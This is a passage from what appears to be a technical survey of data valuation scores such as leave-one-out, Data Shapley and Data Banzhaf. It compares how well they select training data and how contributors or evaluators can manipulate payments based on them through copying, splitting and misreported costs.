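| Beta(4,1) | 0.757 |
| Coalitions of one other example only | 0.750 |
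| Data Shapley | 0.749 |
| Random choice | 0.722 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.612 |
| LOO | 0.564 |

The top four scores are within 0.8 percentage points of one another. The two scores that favour large coalitions did far worse than random choice, and LOO did so on all 15 datasets. Noise alone would make a score about as good as random choice, so something else must have hurt LOO. Perhaps few examples had positive LOO scores, which would have left little data to draw from.

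When Kwon and Zou instead removed the lowest-scoring examples from the full dataset, Data Shapley did slightly better than Beta(16,1). Wang and Jia used neural networks, whose training is noisy, and report that weighting examples by Data Banzhaf scores worked better than weighting them by other semivalues. None of these experiments tested how close the highest-scoring set comes to the best possible one.

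### Duplicates and greedy selection

A utility is submodular if an example never adds more to a coalition than it adds to a smaller coalition inside it. The four-example dataset has this property. If adding data also never lowers the utility, greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain from k examples.

Greedy selection starts with the example that does best alone. It then tries adding each remaining example to the ones already chosen, keeps the best and repeats. In the four-example dataset, it picks A first. B would then add 7 points and D would add 14, so it picks D and reaches 95%. Like a semivalue, greedy selection uses marginal contributions, but at each step it measures them against only one coalition, the examples chosen so far. The drawback is that choosing 100 of 1,000 patients this way requires training the model 95,050 times.

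Fixed scores have no such guarantee, even for submodular utilities. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?*, by Patel, Karimireddy, Fernandez and Zampetakis, proves this with a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. In the proof, the data lie at k + 1 locations, with k identical examples at each. One example from a location is enough to classify every test case there correctly, and one location has slightly more test cases than the others.

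As with the redundant examples earlier, each duplicate's Shapley value is its location's share of the test cases divided by k. The duplicates at the location with slightly more test cases therefore have the k highest values. Keeping only those duplicates gets one location right, while keeping one example from each of k locations would get k right. With k = 10, selecting by Shapley value achieves about a tenth of the best possible utility.

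Changing the coalition size doesn't help here. Every semivalue scores an example by multiplying its location's share of the test cases by the chance that the coalition contains none of the other duplicates there, and this chance is the same for all locations. Leave-one-out (LOO) does better by accident, because it scores every example at zero. Its choice of ten examples from the 110 is therefore random, and a random ten cover about seven of the eleven locations.

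To make LOO fail too, Patel and colleagues add many unimportant locations. Their construction with k = 10 has eleven important locations and 1,000 minor ones, and each minor location has a hundredth as many test cases as an important one. Every location has duplicates, so LOO again chooses at random and achieves about 2% of the best possible utility.

Sampling in proportion to Shapley values, much as Kwon and Zou did, can fail in the same way. Suppose there are ten important locations and 10,000 minor ones, each with a hundredth as many test cases. Together, the minor locations have ten times the Shapley value of the important ones, so they get about 91% of the draws. Ten draws then achieve about 10% of the best possible utility. Patel and colleagues prove that even recalculating the Shapley values after every draw doesn't solve this problem.

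### Curvature

Fixed scores do have a guarantee if redundancy is limited. Curvature, written κ (kappa), measures how much of its value an example can lose when it joins all the others:

κ = 1 − the smallest value, over all examples, of (LOO score) / (gain from the example alone)

If κ = 0, every example adds the same amount to every coalition. If κ = 1, some example is useful alone but adds nothing to the rest, as in the four-example dataset. For submodular utilities that never fall when data are added, Patel and colleagues prove that the k highest-scoring examples achieve at least these shares of the best possible utility:

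- LOO: 1 − e^(−(1−κ))
- Data Shapley: 1 − e^(−(1−κ)²)

At κ = 0.5, these are 39% and 22%. An example's LOO score is then between 50% and 100% of what it would add to any coalition, so each example that LOO picks adds at least half as much as the best available one. A Shapley value can be too high or too low by a factor of two, so an example picked by Shapley value might add only a quarter as much as the best available one.

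Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, prove a guarantee of (1−κ)² for every semivalue. At κ = 0.5 this is 25%, slightly better than the other bound for Data Shapley. For LOO, a short argument gives 1 − κ, or 50%, which is better than both published bounds:

1. The utility of the k chosen examples is at least the sum of their LOO scores, because each adds at least its LOO score to any smaller coalition.
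2. This sum is at least as large as the sum of the LOO scores in the best possible set, because the chosen examples have the highest scores.
3. Each LOO score in the best set is at least 1 − κ times what the example adds alone, and these separate gains add up to at least the best set's utility.

A similar argument gives the same guarantee for a score that uses only the empty coalition, at the opposite extreme from LOO. But these are worst-case limits, so they don't show which score usually selects better data.

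They also give little information about ordinary datasets, where κ is probably close to 1. In the averaging model from the section on small coalitions, a typical example improves the utility by 1/2 when it joins one other example and by about a millionth when it joins 1,000. Even if κ were measured from a coalition of one, 1 − κ would be about two millionths. Chi and colleagues describe their bound as more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success.

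They also tested the effect of redundancy by moving the examples in each class towards one another until they were nearly interchangeable. The average accuracy of the selected sets fell from 0.738 to 0.595 for Data Shapley, from 0.706 to 0.597 for Beta Shapley and from 0.720 to 0.590 for Data Banzhaf. The differences between the scores almost disappeared. But moving the examples also changes what a model can learn from them, so redundancy may not explain the whole fall.

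Patel and colleagues recommend removing near-duplicates first, or scoring clusters, sources or contributors instead of single examples. If five copies form one unit, they can no longer reduce one another's scores.

### Examples that need each other

Greedy selection has its own weakness, because real learners often violate submodularity. The earlier learner that sorts numbers into those below and above 0.5 violates it, because adding 0.4 contributes nothing to the empty coalition but 50 points to a coalition containing 0.6.

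Such cases can make greedy selection worse than a fixed score. Suppose a developer can keep five examples. Five of those on offer are useful only together, and then get ten test cases right. Five others each get one test case right on their own. The methods score the examples as follows:

| Method | Each member of the group | Each of the others | Test cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection, first step | 0 | 1 | 5 |
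| Beta(16,1) | 0.002 | 1 | 5 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.625 | 1 | 5 |
| Data Shapley | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| LOO | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The choice of coalition size determines the result here. Greedy selection starts from the empty coalition and never finds the group, because the group's first four members add nothing.

Sometimes no method can do well. Suppose a buyer can afford 1,000 examples and can choose them from 1,000 groups. One group in twenty becomes useful once the buyer has 20 examples from it, and the rest never do within the budget. If the buyer must buy 20 examples from a group to learn which kind it is, the budget covers 50 groups, of which 2.5 are useful on average. A buyer who knew the useful groups in advance could buy 20 examples from each of about 50 useful groups. Patel and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind, which also applies to greedy selection.

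These problems should shrink when the developer already has a large core of data. Once the sorting learner has examples on both sides of 0.5, another example can only narrow the gap around the boundary. With a core of m random examples, the largest violation of submodularity is at most 4/m on average, or 0.4 percentage points for m = 1,000. But the guarantee for greedy selection weakens in proportion to this violation multiplied by k, the number of new examples selected. For k = 100, the product is 40 percentage points, far more than the new examples could add.

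Patel and colleagues also looked for violations with logistic regression and with a small network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. They compared how much an example added to a random coalition with how much it added to a larger coalition that contained the first. The largest violations shrank as the pool of data grew. But they drew the coalitions from inside the pool and didn't require them to contain a fixed core, so the experiment tests the idea only indirectly.

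### Good data mixed with bad

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, ask when the highest Shapley values do identify the best set. They first give another example of the problem that Fried describes, in which the best selection differs even though the scores are identical. Suppose three hospitals offer data. In the first situation, each hospital's data cover a different third of the test cases. In the second, the first two hospitals have the same data, which cover two thirds of the test cases, and the third hospital's data cover the rest. Each hospital's Shapley value is 1/3 in both situations. Buying from the first and third hospitals covers 67% of the test cases in the first situation and 100% in the second.

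For a given list of scores and two subsets of the data, there are generally two utility functions that produce those scores but rank the subsets in opposite orders. This holds for LOO and Data Banzhaf too. But this result allows any utility function, and real ones are more regular.

In a favourable case, the data contain clean and bad examples, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the utility. Every clean example then scores at least as high as every bad one. If there are k clean examples and no ties, the k highest-scoring examples form the best possible set of k examples. Wang and colleagues prove this for Data Shapley, but the same reasoning applies to every semivalue, because a clean example contributes at least as much as a bad one at every coalition size. Coalition size therefore matters here only because of ties and noise, as in the search for wrong labels.

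They identify a second favourable case, in which each example has a fixed weight and the utility depends only on the sum of the weights and increases with it. For instance, the training examples in a classifier might each cast a weighted vote on a single test point. Data Shapley is then optimal for every k. Again, all semivalues give the same order apart from ties, because the example with the larger weight is at least as good in every coalition.

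Wang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, flipping different shares of the labels. They compared each subset chosen by Data Shapley with 50,000 random subsets of the same size. On the original datasets, Data Shapley did about as well as the average random subset and much worse than the best one. When many labels were wrong, it matched or beat the best random subset. They used the same validation data to score the examples and test the selections, which probably overstates the performance of both Data Shapley and the best random subset.

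Wang and colleagues also suggest predicting whether Data Shapley will work by fitting a formula of the second favourable kind to the utilities already collected while estimating the scores. On noisy versions of the same dataset, a good fit usually meant a good selection. They are less sure that the fit can be compared between different kinds of data.

### The cost of choosing by fixed scores

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, calculated how much fixed scores lose when a dataset consists of r equally large and equally important groups of duplicates. All examples then have the same score, so keeping the top k is a random choice. In a large dataset, it covers on average

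r · (1 − (1 − 1/r)^k)

groups. With ten groups and ten examples, this is 6.5, while greedy selection covers all ten. With 50 examples, a random choice covers 9.95, so the difference almost disappears.

They found a similar pattern in a simulation with ten classes. Their greedy method doesn't retrain the model. At each step, it adds the example that most improves how well the selection represents the rest of the data, judged by the similarity of the examples' features. The accuracies (in per cent) were:

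| Examples kept | Random choice | LOO | Data Shapley | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.9 | 24.9 | 39.0 | 49.0 |
| 10 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 61.5 | 89.5 |
| 20 | 82.1 | 36.4 | 75.7 | 92.8 |
| 50 | 89.7 | 46.4 | 92.4 | 94.2 |

Bai and Zhi used a version of Data Shapley for nearest-neighbour classifiers to choose ten training photographs from CIFAR-10. Keeping the ten highest-scoring photographs gave an accuracy of 43%, compared with 54% for random choice and 78% for greedy selection. On average, those ten photographs came from only six of the ten classes. Keeping the highest-scoring photograph in each class raised the accuracy to 68%, using the same scores.

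Balancing the classes may therefore matter more than choosing the right coalition size. With another score, based on how typical an example is of its class, balancing beat greedy selection on three of four image datasets and tied on the fourth. Balancing works when the labels match the groups the model has to learn. If the labels are missing or too broad, Bai and Zhi recommend greedy coverage instead, but that also fails when the features don't separate the relevant groups.

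Fixed scores can also work well when groups differ in size. Suppose there are nine unique examples and 91 duplicates of a tenth, all ten kinds are equally important, and the budget is nine. Selecting the highest-scoring examples under either Data Shapley or LOO gives the nine unique ones, which is an optimal choice. Nine examples picked at random would cover only 1.8 kinds on average. A score that uses only the empty coalition gives every example the same value, since each adds the same amount alone.

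Chi and colleagues measured the remaining loss exactly for small datasets by finding the order of examples with the highest average utility over all selection sizes, which requires knowing the utility of every subset. Across eight datasets, the best existing method was between 8% and 24% worse than this order. The best method was Data Shapley on three datasets, Beta Shapley on two and random order on one, so no coalition size was always best.

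For larger datasets, they link each training example to similar validation examples with the same label, then greedily choose the training examples that cover the most validation data. With a budget of 500 examples, the average accuracy was 82.8%, against 82.1% for Beta Shapley and 82.0% for Data Shapley. They also chose 10,000 of 200,000 instructions for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which then averaged 63.9% on three tests, compared with 62.8% for random choice. The gains are much smaller than in the simulation with ten examples, as the formula for duplicates would suggest.

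### A separate score for each test case

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep the Shapley values but use them differently. They argue that a single score hides which test cases an example helps with, and that adding up the scores of a selection ignores overlap. Their method, NASH, gives each example a separate Shapley value φᵢ(v) for every validation case v. It then looks for the selection M of k examples that minimises

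sum over v of exp(−λ · sum over i in M of φᵢ(v))

where λ is a positive constant. Once the selection has a high total for one validation case, raising that total further hardly changes the result, so other cases become more important. NASH chooses the examples greedily.

Suppose any one of three duplicates is enough for case X, and any one of four others is enough for case Y. Each of the three has a Shapley value of 1/3, and each of the four has 1/4, so the two highest-scoring examples both help with X. With λ = 5, the first duplicate for X lowers the sum by 0.81. A second would lower it by only 0.15, while one for Y would lower it by 0.71, so NASH chooses one example for each case. If λ is very small, the formula is almost linear, and NASH chooses two duplicates for X, as ordinary Data Shapley does.

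This needs no extra training, because every model trained to estimate the scores already makes a prediction for each validation case. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples with 5,000 validation cases took about 53 seconds once the scores were known. NASH did better than Data Shapley and random choice at every selection size in the main experiments, which included logistic regression and fine-tuning two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B. It also stayed ahead when Tian and colleagues added wrong labels, although Data Shapley improved. They measured success by validation accuracy, which the method itself tries to raise, so the advantage on new data could be smaller.

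The formula assumes diminishing returns for each validation case, so it could choose two members of a group of five that is useful only when complete. NASH also trains all its models before it chooses anything. Patel and colleagues constructed an artificial utility that works like a combination lock, where each correct choice reveals whether the next one is correct. Greedy selection with retraining achieves the maximum utility of k, while any method that selects the same number of coalitions in advance achieves at most 6 on average.

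Coalition size still matters with NASH. Tian and colleagues found that LOO did worse than Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf even when they used it in the new formula. Beta(4,1), which favours small coalitions, could have an advantage for very small selections. Beta(1,4), which favours large coalitions, did poorly even for large selections. Tian and colleagues suggest that it chooses less helpful examples while the selection is still small.

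## Evidence from paying contributors: evaluator discretion and copied data

When a developer uses scores only to choose training data, everyone involved benefits if the scores are accurate. But when scores set payments, contributors can profit from inflating their own, and whoever calculates the scores can favour some contributors over others. How easily they can do either depends partly on which coalition sizes the score uses.

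### Coalitions too small to train on

The evaluator has the most freedom with the smallest coalitions. Diehl and Wilson give the example of ordinary linear regression with 1,000 records and 100 input variables. Fewer than 100 records can't determine the coefficients, so the evaluator has to decide what a coalition of 80 is worth. The evaluator could switch to a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and works with any number of records, or give the coalition the same utility as no data. Both choices are reasonable, and neither affects the model trained on all 1,000 records. The choice can also come from a software default. One data valuation package ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples unless the user changes the setting.

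This choice can change who earns the most. In the four-example dataset, suppose the evaluator decides that one example is too little to train on and gives every coalition of one an accuracy of 50%, the same as no data. D's Shapley value rises from 10.5 to 13 and A's falls from 11.5 to about 10.7, while LOO scores don't change. At $1,000 per point of Shapley value, D gains $2,500 and goes from the lowest-paid contributor to the highest-paid. If the buyer instead divides a fixed sum in proportion to the scores, D's share rises from 23% to 29% with Shapley values, but only from 27% to 29% with Banzhaf values.

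Diehl and Wilson measured how much the evaluator's choice of threshold could change payouts on real datasets. The evaluator could choose any threshold up to 10% of the data, and coalitions smaller than the threshold were assigned the utility of no data. Payouts were scaled so that the average contributor received one unit. On a credit dataset, the difference between a contributor's best and worst Shapley payout had a median of about 5 units and reached 15 for some contributors.

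No single threshold raises everyone's payout by 5 units, because Shapley values always have the same total. One unit is the full model's gain over no data divided by the number of contributors, so it is tiny when the model barely beats an untrained one. A difference of 5 units may then mean little for accuracy, but it still greatly changes a contributor's share of the money.

Data Banzhaf rankings were much steadier than Data Shapley rankings when the threshold changed, because Data Banzhaf gives small coalitions hardly any weight. Beta(16,1) is probably even more sensitive to the threshold than Data Shapley, since in a dataset of 1,001 examples it puts about 81% of its weight on coalitions with less than 10% of the data.

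Data Banzhaf lost its advantage when Diehl and Wilson varied other parts of the utility. Its rankings changed about as much as Shapley rankings when Diehl and Wilson replaced the mean squared error with its square root, or changed the relative weight of false alarms and missed cases. Taking the square root does not change LOO rankings, because every LOO score compares the same full model with a model that lacks one example, but changing the relative weight of the errors can change them.

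A dishonest evaluator can exploit the threshold without training any more models. It can use the utilities already collected to recalculate the scores for each threshold, then pick the threshold that pays a favoured contributor most. Diehl and Wilson drew random groups containing a tenth of the data and found that the evaluator could also raise a group's total payout, without the members' gains and losses cancelling out.

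Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, propose filling small coalitions up to a minimum size with uninformative examples, such as real inputs with shuffled labels. The utility then rises more gradually from its no-data level as real data replace the filler. But someone still has to choose the minimum size and the filler.

### Disclosing the evaluator's choices

The evaluator also makes choices before any training starts. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, deleted between 1% and 30% of the entries in nine data tables. They handled the gaps in 12 common ways, such as removing incomplete rows or inserting column averages, and compared the resulting scores. On data about contraceptive choice, the Shapley rankings from two of these methods had a Kendall correlation of only 0.32, which means they ordered about a third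 of all pairs differently. Sampling noise in the Shapley estimates may explain part of this. LOO and Banzhaf rankings changed too, so avoiding small coalitions doesn't prevent such changes.

Scores may undervalue some kinds of examples more than others. In a dataset of climate simulations, 91.3% of which ran successfully, two Shapley-based scores gave lower values to the rare failures. Naggita and LaChance warn that scores may similarly undervalue data from underrepresented groups, and argue against using scores to set prices.

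*Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that Shapley values can also change with the amount of noise in the validation set, or with how well it covers cases near class boundaries, even when the validation cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

Naggita and LaChance propose that Data Valuation Cards, or DValCards, accompany scores wherever people use them. A card would state the intended use, the design choices and the performance of the scores. Contributors would then see choices that are otherwise hidden from them, but an evaluator could still try many settings and disclose only the most convenient. Publishing the card before calculating any scores would make that harder.

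The validation set, however, has to stay secret at least until everyone has submitted their data. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* that contributors who know the validation set can discard data that don't suit it.

### Copying

Contributors can also manipulate payments by copying data. Suppose two people hold the same item, such as a batch of X-rays, and the model needs only one copy of it. The item is worth 1. One person submits it once, and the other submits c copies under different names. The copies form a redundant group of c + 1, so each one matters only when all the others are absent. The copier's total score is

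- 0 with LOO
- c/(c+1) with Data Shapley
- c/2ᶜ with Data Banzhaf
- 16c/(c+16) with Beta(16,1)

| Copies submitted | LOO | Data Shapley | Data Banzhaf | Beta(16,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 2.53 |

With Beta(16,1), the total approaches 16 as the number of copies grows, for an item worth 1.

The effect of coalition size is clearest when each data point is included with a fixed probability p. A copy can add value only if the copier's other c − 1 copies are absent, so c copies earn c(1−p)^(c−1) times as much as one. At p = 10%, nine copies earn 3.9 times as much as one. At p = 1/2, a second copy makes no difference and further copies reduce the total. Above 1/2, even the second copy reduces it. Copying therefore increases the copier's total only when coalitions contain less than half of the data on average.

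Data Shapley averages over all values of p, but copying shifts that average towards small coalitions. When examples arrive in random order, the first of the copier's copies earns all the credit, and if there are many copies, the first tends to arrive early, when few other examples are present. Sixteen copies earn exactly as much in total under Data Shapley as one copy would under Beta(16,1).

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues proved general versions of these results in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020). They assume that the utility has diminishing returns and that another copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has one. Under Data Shapley, extra copies never lower the copier's total, which approaches the value of the item on its own. Under Data Banzhaf and LOO, extra copies never raise the total, which approaches zero. Slightly altered copies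 earn little more than exact ones if the alterations add little to the model.

Han and colleagues also designed a robust version of the Shapley value. It reduces the weight on each coalition smaller than half the data to the weight of a medium-sized one. Under this version, the copier's total in the example above falls from 0.5 to 0.33 and then to 0.25 as the number of copies rises to three. However, the scores no longer add up to the total value.

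The assumption that extra copies add nothing may not hold for real models. In the language-model experiment by Meeus and colleagues, five near-duplicates together scored about 1.8 times as much as one unique record, even with coalitions of half the data. They measured utility by how well the model predicted the record itself, so the result may not carry over to a buyer who measures performance on other cases.

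Fixed budgets can also weaken Data Banzhaf's resistance. If the buyer has no other data to pay for and rescales the scores to fit a budget, someone with three of the four copies gets 75% of the money, because all four have the same score. Other data in the market reduce this problem. With nine more items worth 1 each, going from one copy to three changes the copier's share of the budget as follows:

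| Score | Share with one copy | Share with three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 5% | 7.5% |
| Data Banzhaf | 5% | 3.9% |
| Beta(16,1) | 8.6% | 20.4% |

Copying can hurt others even when the copier gains nothing. Under unscaled Data Banzhaf, going from one copy to three lowers the copier's payment by 0.125 and the rival's by 0.375, which a competitor might consider worthwhile. Someone who has no data and copies an item from its only owner raises their own payment from 0 to 0.5 under both Data Banzhaf and Data Shapley. Under LOO, the thief still receives nothing, but the owner's payment falls from 1 to 0.

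### Splitting

A contributor can also divide a dataset among several accounts without copying anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, analyse two contributors whose data are useful only together. One contributor splits their data into parts, all of which the model needs. The table compares this with the copying example.

| Manipulation | LOO | Data Shapley | Data Banzhaf | Beta(16,1) |
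|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies instead of one | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0.375 | 0.94 → 2.53 |
| Three necessary parts instead of one whole | 1 → 3 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0.375 | 0.06 → 0.003 |

Large coalitions make splitting profitable because each part appears essential when all the others are present, while small coalitions make copying profitable. Data Shapley is open to both, but Data Banzhaf rewards neither in these examples. Burnat and Davidson use the splitting example to prove that no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and prevent people from profiting by opening more accounts.

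They also simulated a market with eight contributors, each with 60 examples. One contributor tried different manipulations, and the table shows the payment for each as a multiple of the payment for honest participation.

| Manipulation | Data Shapley | Data Banzhaf | Beta(2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the data among three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| Duplicating data across two accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 1.48 |

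LOO payments fell on average, but they varied too much between runs for a firm conclusion.

A contributor can raise its total Shapley value by splitting its data, even when no part is essential. Suppose two hospitals each have two equally good batches of data. One batch raises accuracy by 25 points, two by 35, three by 40 and all four by 42. If each hospital counts as one player, each has a Shapley value of 21. If the first hospital registers its batches under two companies, its total rises to 23 and the other hospital's falls to 19. If the second hospital then does the same, both totals return to 21.

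Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack, and their Faithful Group Shapley Value prevents it. They pay each owner the sum of the Shapley values of the owner's individual examples, so regrouping the examples doesn't change the total payment for them. In the hospital example, each batch earns 10.5 regardless of who registers it. Adding up example-level Banzhaf or LOO scores would also prevent the attack, but of the three, only Shapley scores always add up to the total value.

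Lee and colleagues tested the method on the image generator Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on 30 images of each of four brands' logos. When Google's and Sprite's images were each split into two groups, ordinary group Shapley values gave both brands a larger share of the royalties. Each received more than Vodafone even for generated images of Vodafone's logo. With the faithful version, the shares hardly changed. But the faithful version does not protect against copying, because every copy counts as another example. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, and describe a general defence against both splitting and copying as an open problem.

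### Identifying copies and their owners

Burnat and Davidson's own solution, called a quotient semivalue, groups copies before scoring them. It works in three steps:

1. Link examples that have the same source record or are very similar, and treat each linked cluster as one player.
2. Reduce each cluster to a standard form, for instance by keeping one of several identical examples, and calculate a semivalue for each cluster.
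3. Divide each cluster's score among the accounts that contributed to it.

In the simulated market, this reduced the Shapley payment for duplicated data from 1.74 times the honest payment to 0.96. The payment for pure splitting stayed at about 1.6 times the honest one because nothing in the examples connected the accounts. When the researchers gave the method the true owners of the accounts, splitting brought no gain.

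The similarity threshold is hard to set. When it was too low, the method merged data from independent contributors, and a contributor who only split their data earned 1.84 times the honest amount, more than without clustering. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the method needed a threshold of at least 0.90 to stop contributors from profiting from near-duplicates. On news articles, 0.90 worked but 0.95 didn't.

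Dividing the money within a cluster brings back the original problem. If the copier and the rival from the copying example share a cluster worth 1, and each account receives an equal part, the copier still earns 0.75 by using three accounts. Paying each person equally would limit the copier to 0.5, but it requires knowing who owns each account.

If reliable records show where data came from, the buyer can score originals before copies. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) recommends restricting the order of arrival in this way to stop copiers from taking part of the owner's pay. In the theft example above, the owner would receive 1 and the thief 0. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to altered and synthetic data in *Rethinking Data Value*. They found that ordinary Shapley values shift payment from useful originals towards redundant derivatives.

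In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) also allow softer priorities, which make some contributors more likely to come first without requiring it. They suggest varying these priorities to see how much the payments depend on them. Such methods need reliable records, because a copier who can falsify a date could take the owner's place.

### Honest reports

Contributors may also lie about their costs. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, study a buyer who decides how much data to take from each seller after the sellers report their costs. They show that LOO and Shapley payments both give sellers a reason to misreport.

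Suppose two sellers offer interchangeable datasets, and the buyer needs only one, worth $10. Supplying it would cost the first seller $3 and the second $5, so the first should supply it. With LOO payments, the first seller would receive nothing because the second could have replaced them, so they would lose $3. They can avoid this loss by claiming a cost of $6, so that the buyer chooses the second seller. With Shapley payments, each seller receives $5 whoever supplies the data. If the first seller claims a cost of $6, they still receive $5 but avoid spending $3.

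Fan and colleagues recommend two payment rules from auction theory, the Myerson and Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules, which agree in this example. The first seller receives $5, the highest cost they could have reported and still made the sale. They would receive the same amount if they reported any lower cost, so lying can't raise it. Fan and colleagues prove that Myerson payments are the smallest that ensure honest reports without making sellers lose money. But the payment also depends on the other seller's costs, so it isn't a measure of the data's contribution alone.

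Contributors can lie in another way when they keep their data and take part in each training run themselves, as hospitals might to protect privacy. To compute the LOO score of one part of a hospital's data, the organiser trains a model without that part but with the hospital's other data. If the hospital secretly supplies bad data for that run, the missing part looks valuable.

In *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) show that such attacks work against LOO, Shapley, Beta Shapley and Banzhaf values. In their experiments, a contributor's Shapley value rose by up to 210% and its LOO score by four orders of magnitude. They propose an alternative, Truth-Shapley, that makes honest participation the best strategy. A buyer who holds all the data can avoid these attacks by training every model without the contributors' help.

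Sim and colleagues look for payments that reward people for submitting their true data. They use Bayesian models, which express predictions as probabilities, and measure utility by the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a secret validation set. Forecasters get the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of −0.61 from saying 70%, but −0.76 from saying 90%. Submitting the same data three times tends to make the model overconfident in a similar way, which lowers its expected score.

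In this setting, a score that uses only the empty coalition rewards honest submission whatever other contributors do, because their data don't affect it. For the same reason, it pays as much for data that many others have as for unique data, so it fails one of Sim and colleagues' fairness conditions. The other semivalues reward honesty if the other contributors are honest too. In tests with three contributors, honest data earned the most when the validation set was reliable, but with enough noise in that set, withholding or corrupting data could earn more.

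The guarantee assumes that each contributor submits only one dataset. Without that condition, a contributor could submit the same data from three accounts and receive its full value three times under the empty-coalition score. That score therefore gives very little protection against false accounts, even though its weighting gives the strongest protection against false data.

### Honest data that overlap

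Protection against copying can also leave honest contributors with almost nothing. Suppose ten hospitals independently collect interchangeable datasets, and the model needs any one of them. The data are worth 1 in total. The payments would be:

| Score | Each hospital | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0 | 0 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Data Shapley | 0.1 | 1 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.64 | 6.4 |

If LOO payments led all ten hospitals to withdraw, the buyer would lose the full value of the data. But LOO and Data Banzhaf pay so little here for the same reason that they discourage copying.

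A semivalue can't distinguish the two situations, because it depends only on what each coalition achieves. Ten accounts get the same scores whether they belong to ten hospitals or to one hospital and a copier with nine names. Burnat and Davidson make the same point about any rule that uses only the data and the account names. A buyer who can verify the owners could treat each owner as one player and use Shapley values. Ten hospitals would then be paid 0.1 each, while a hospital and a copier would be paid 0.5 each, however many copies the copier submits. Without that information, the buyer has to accept either some reward for false accounts or very low payments for honest data that others also have.
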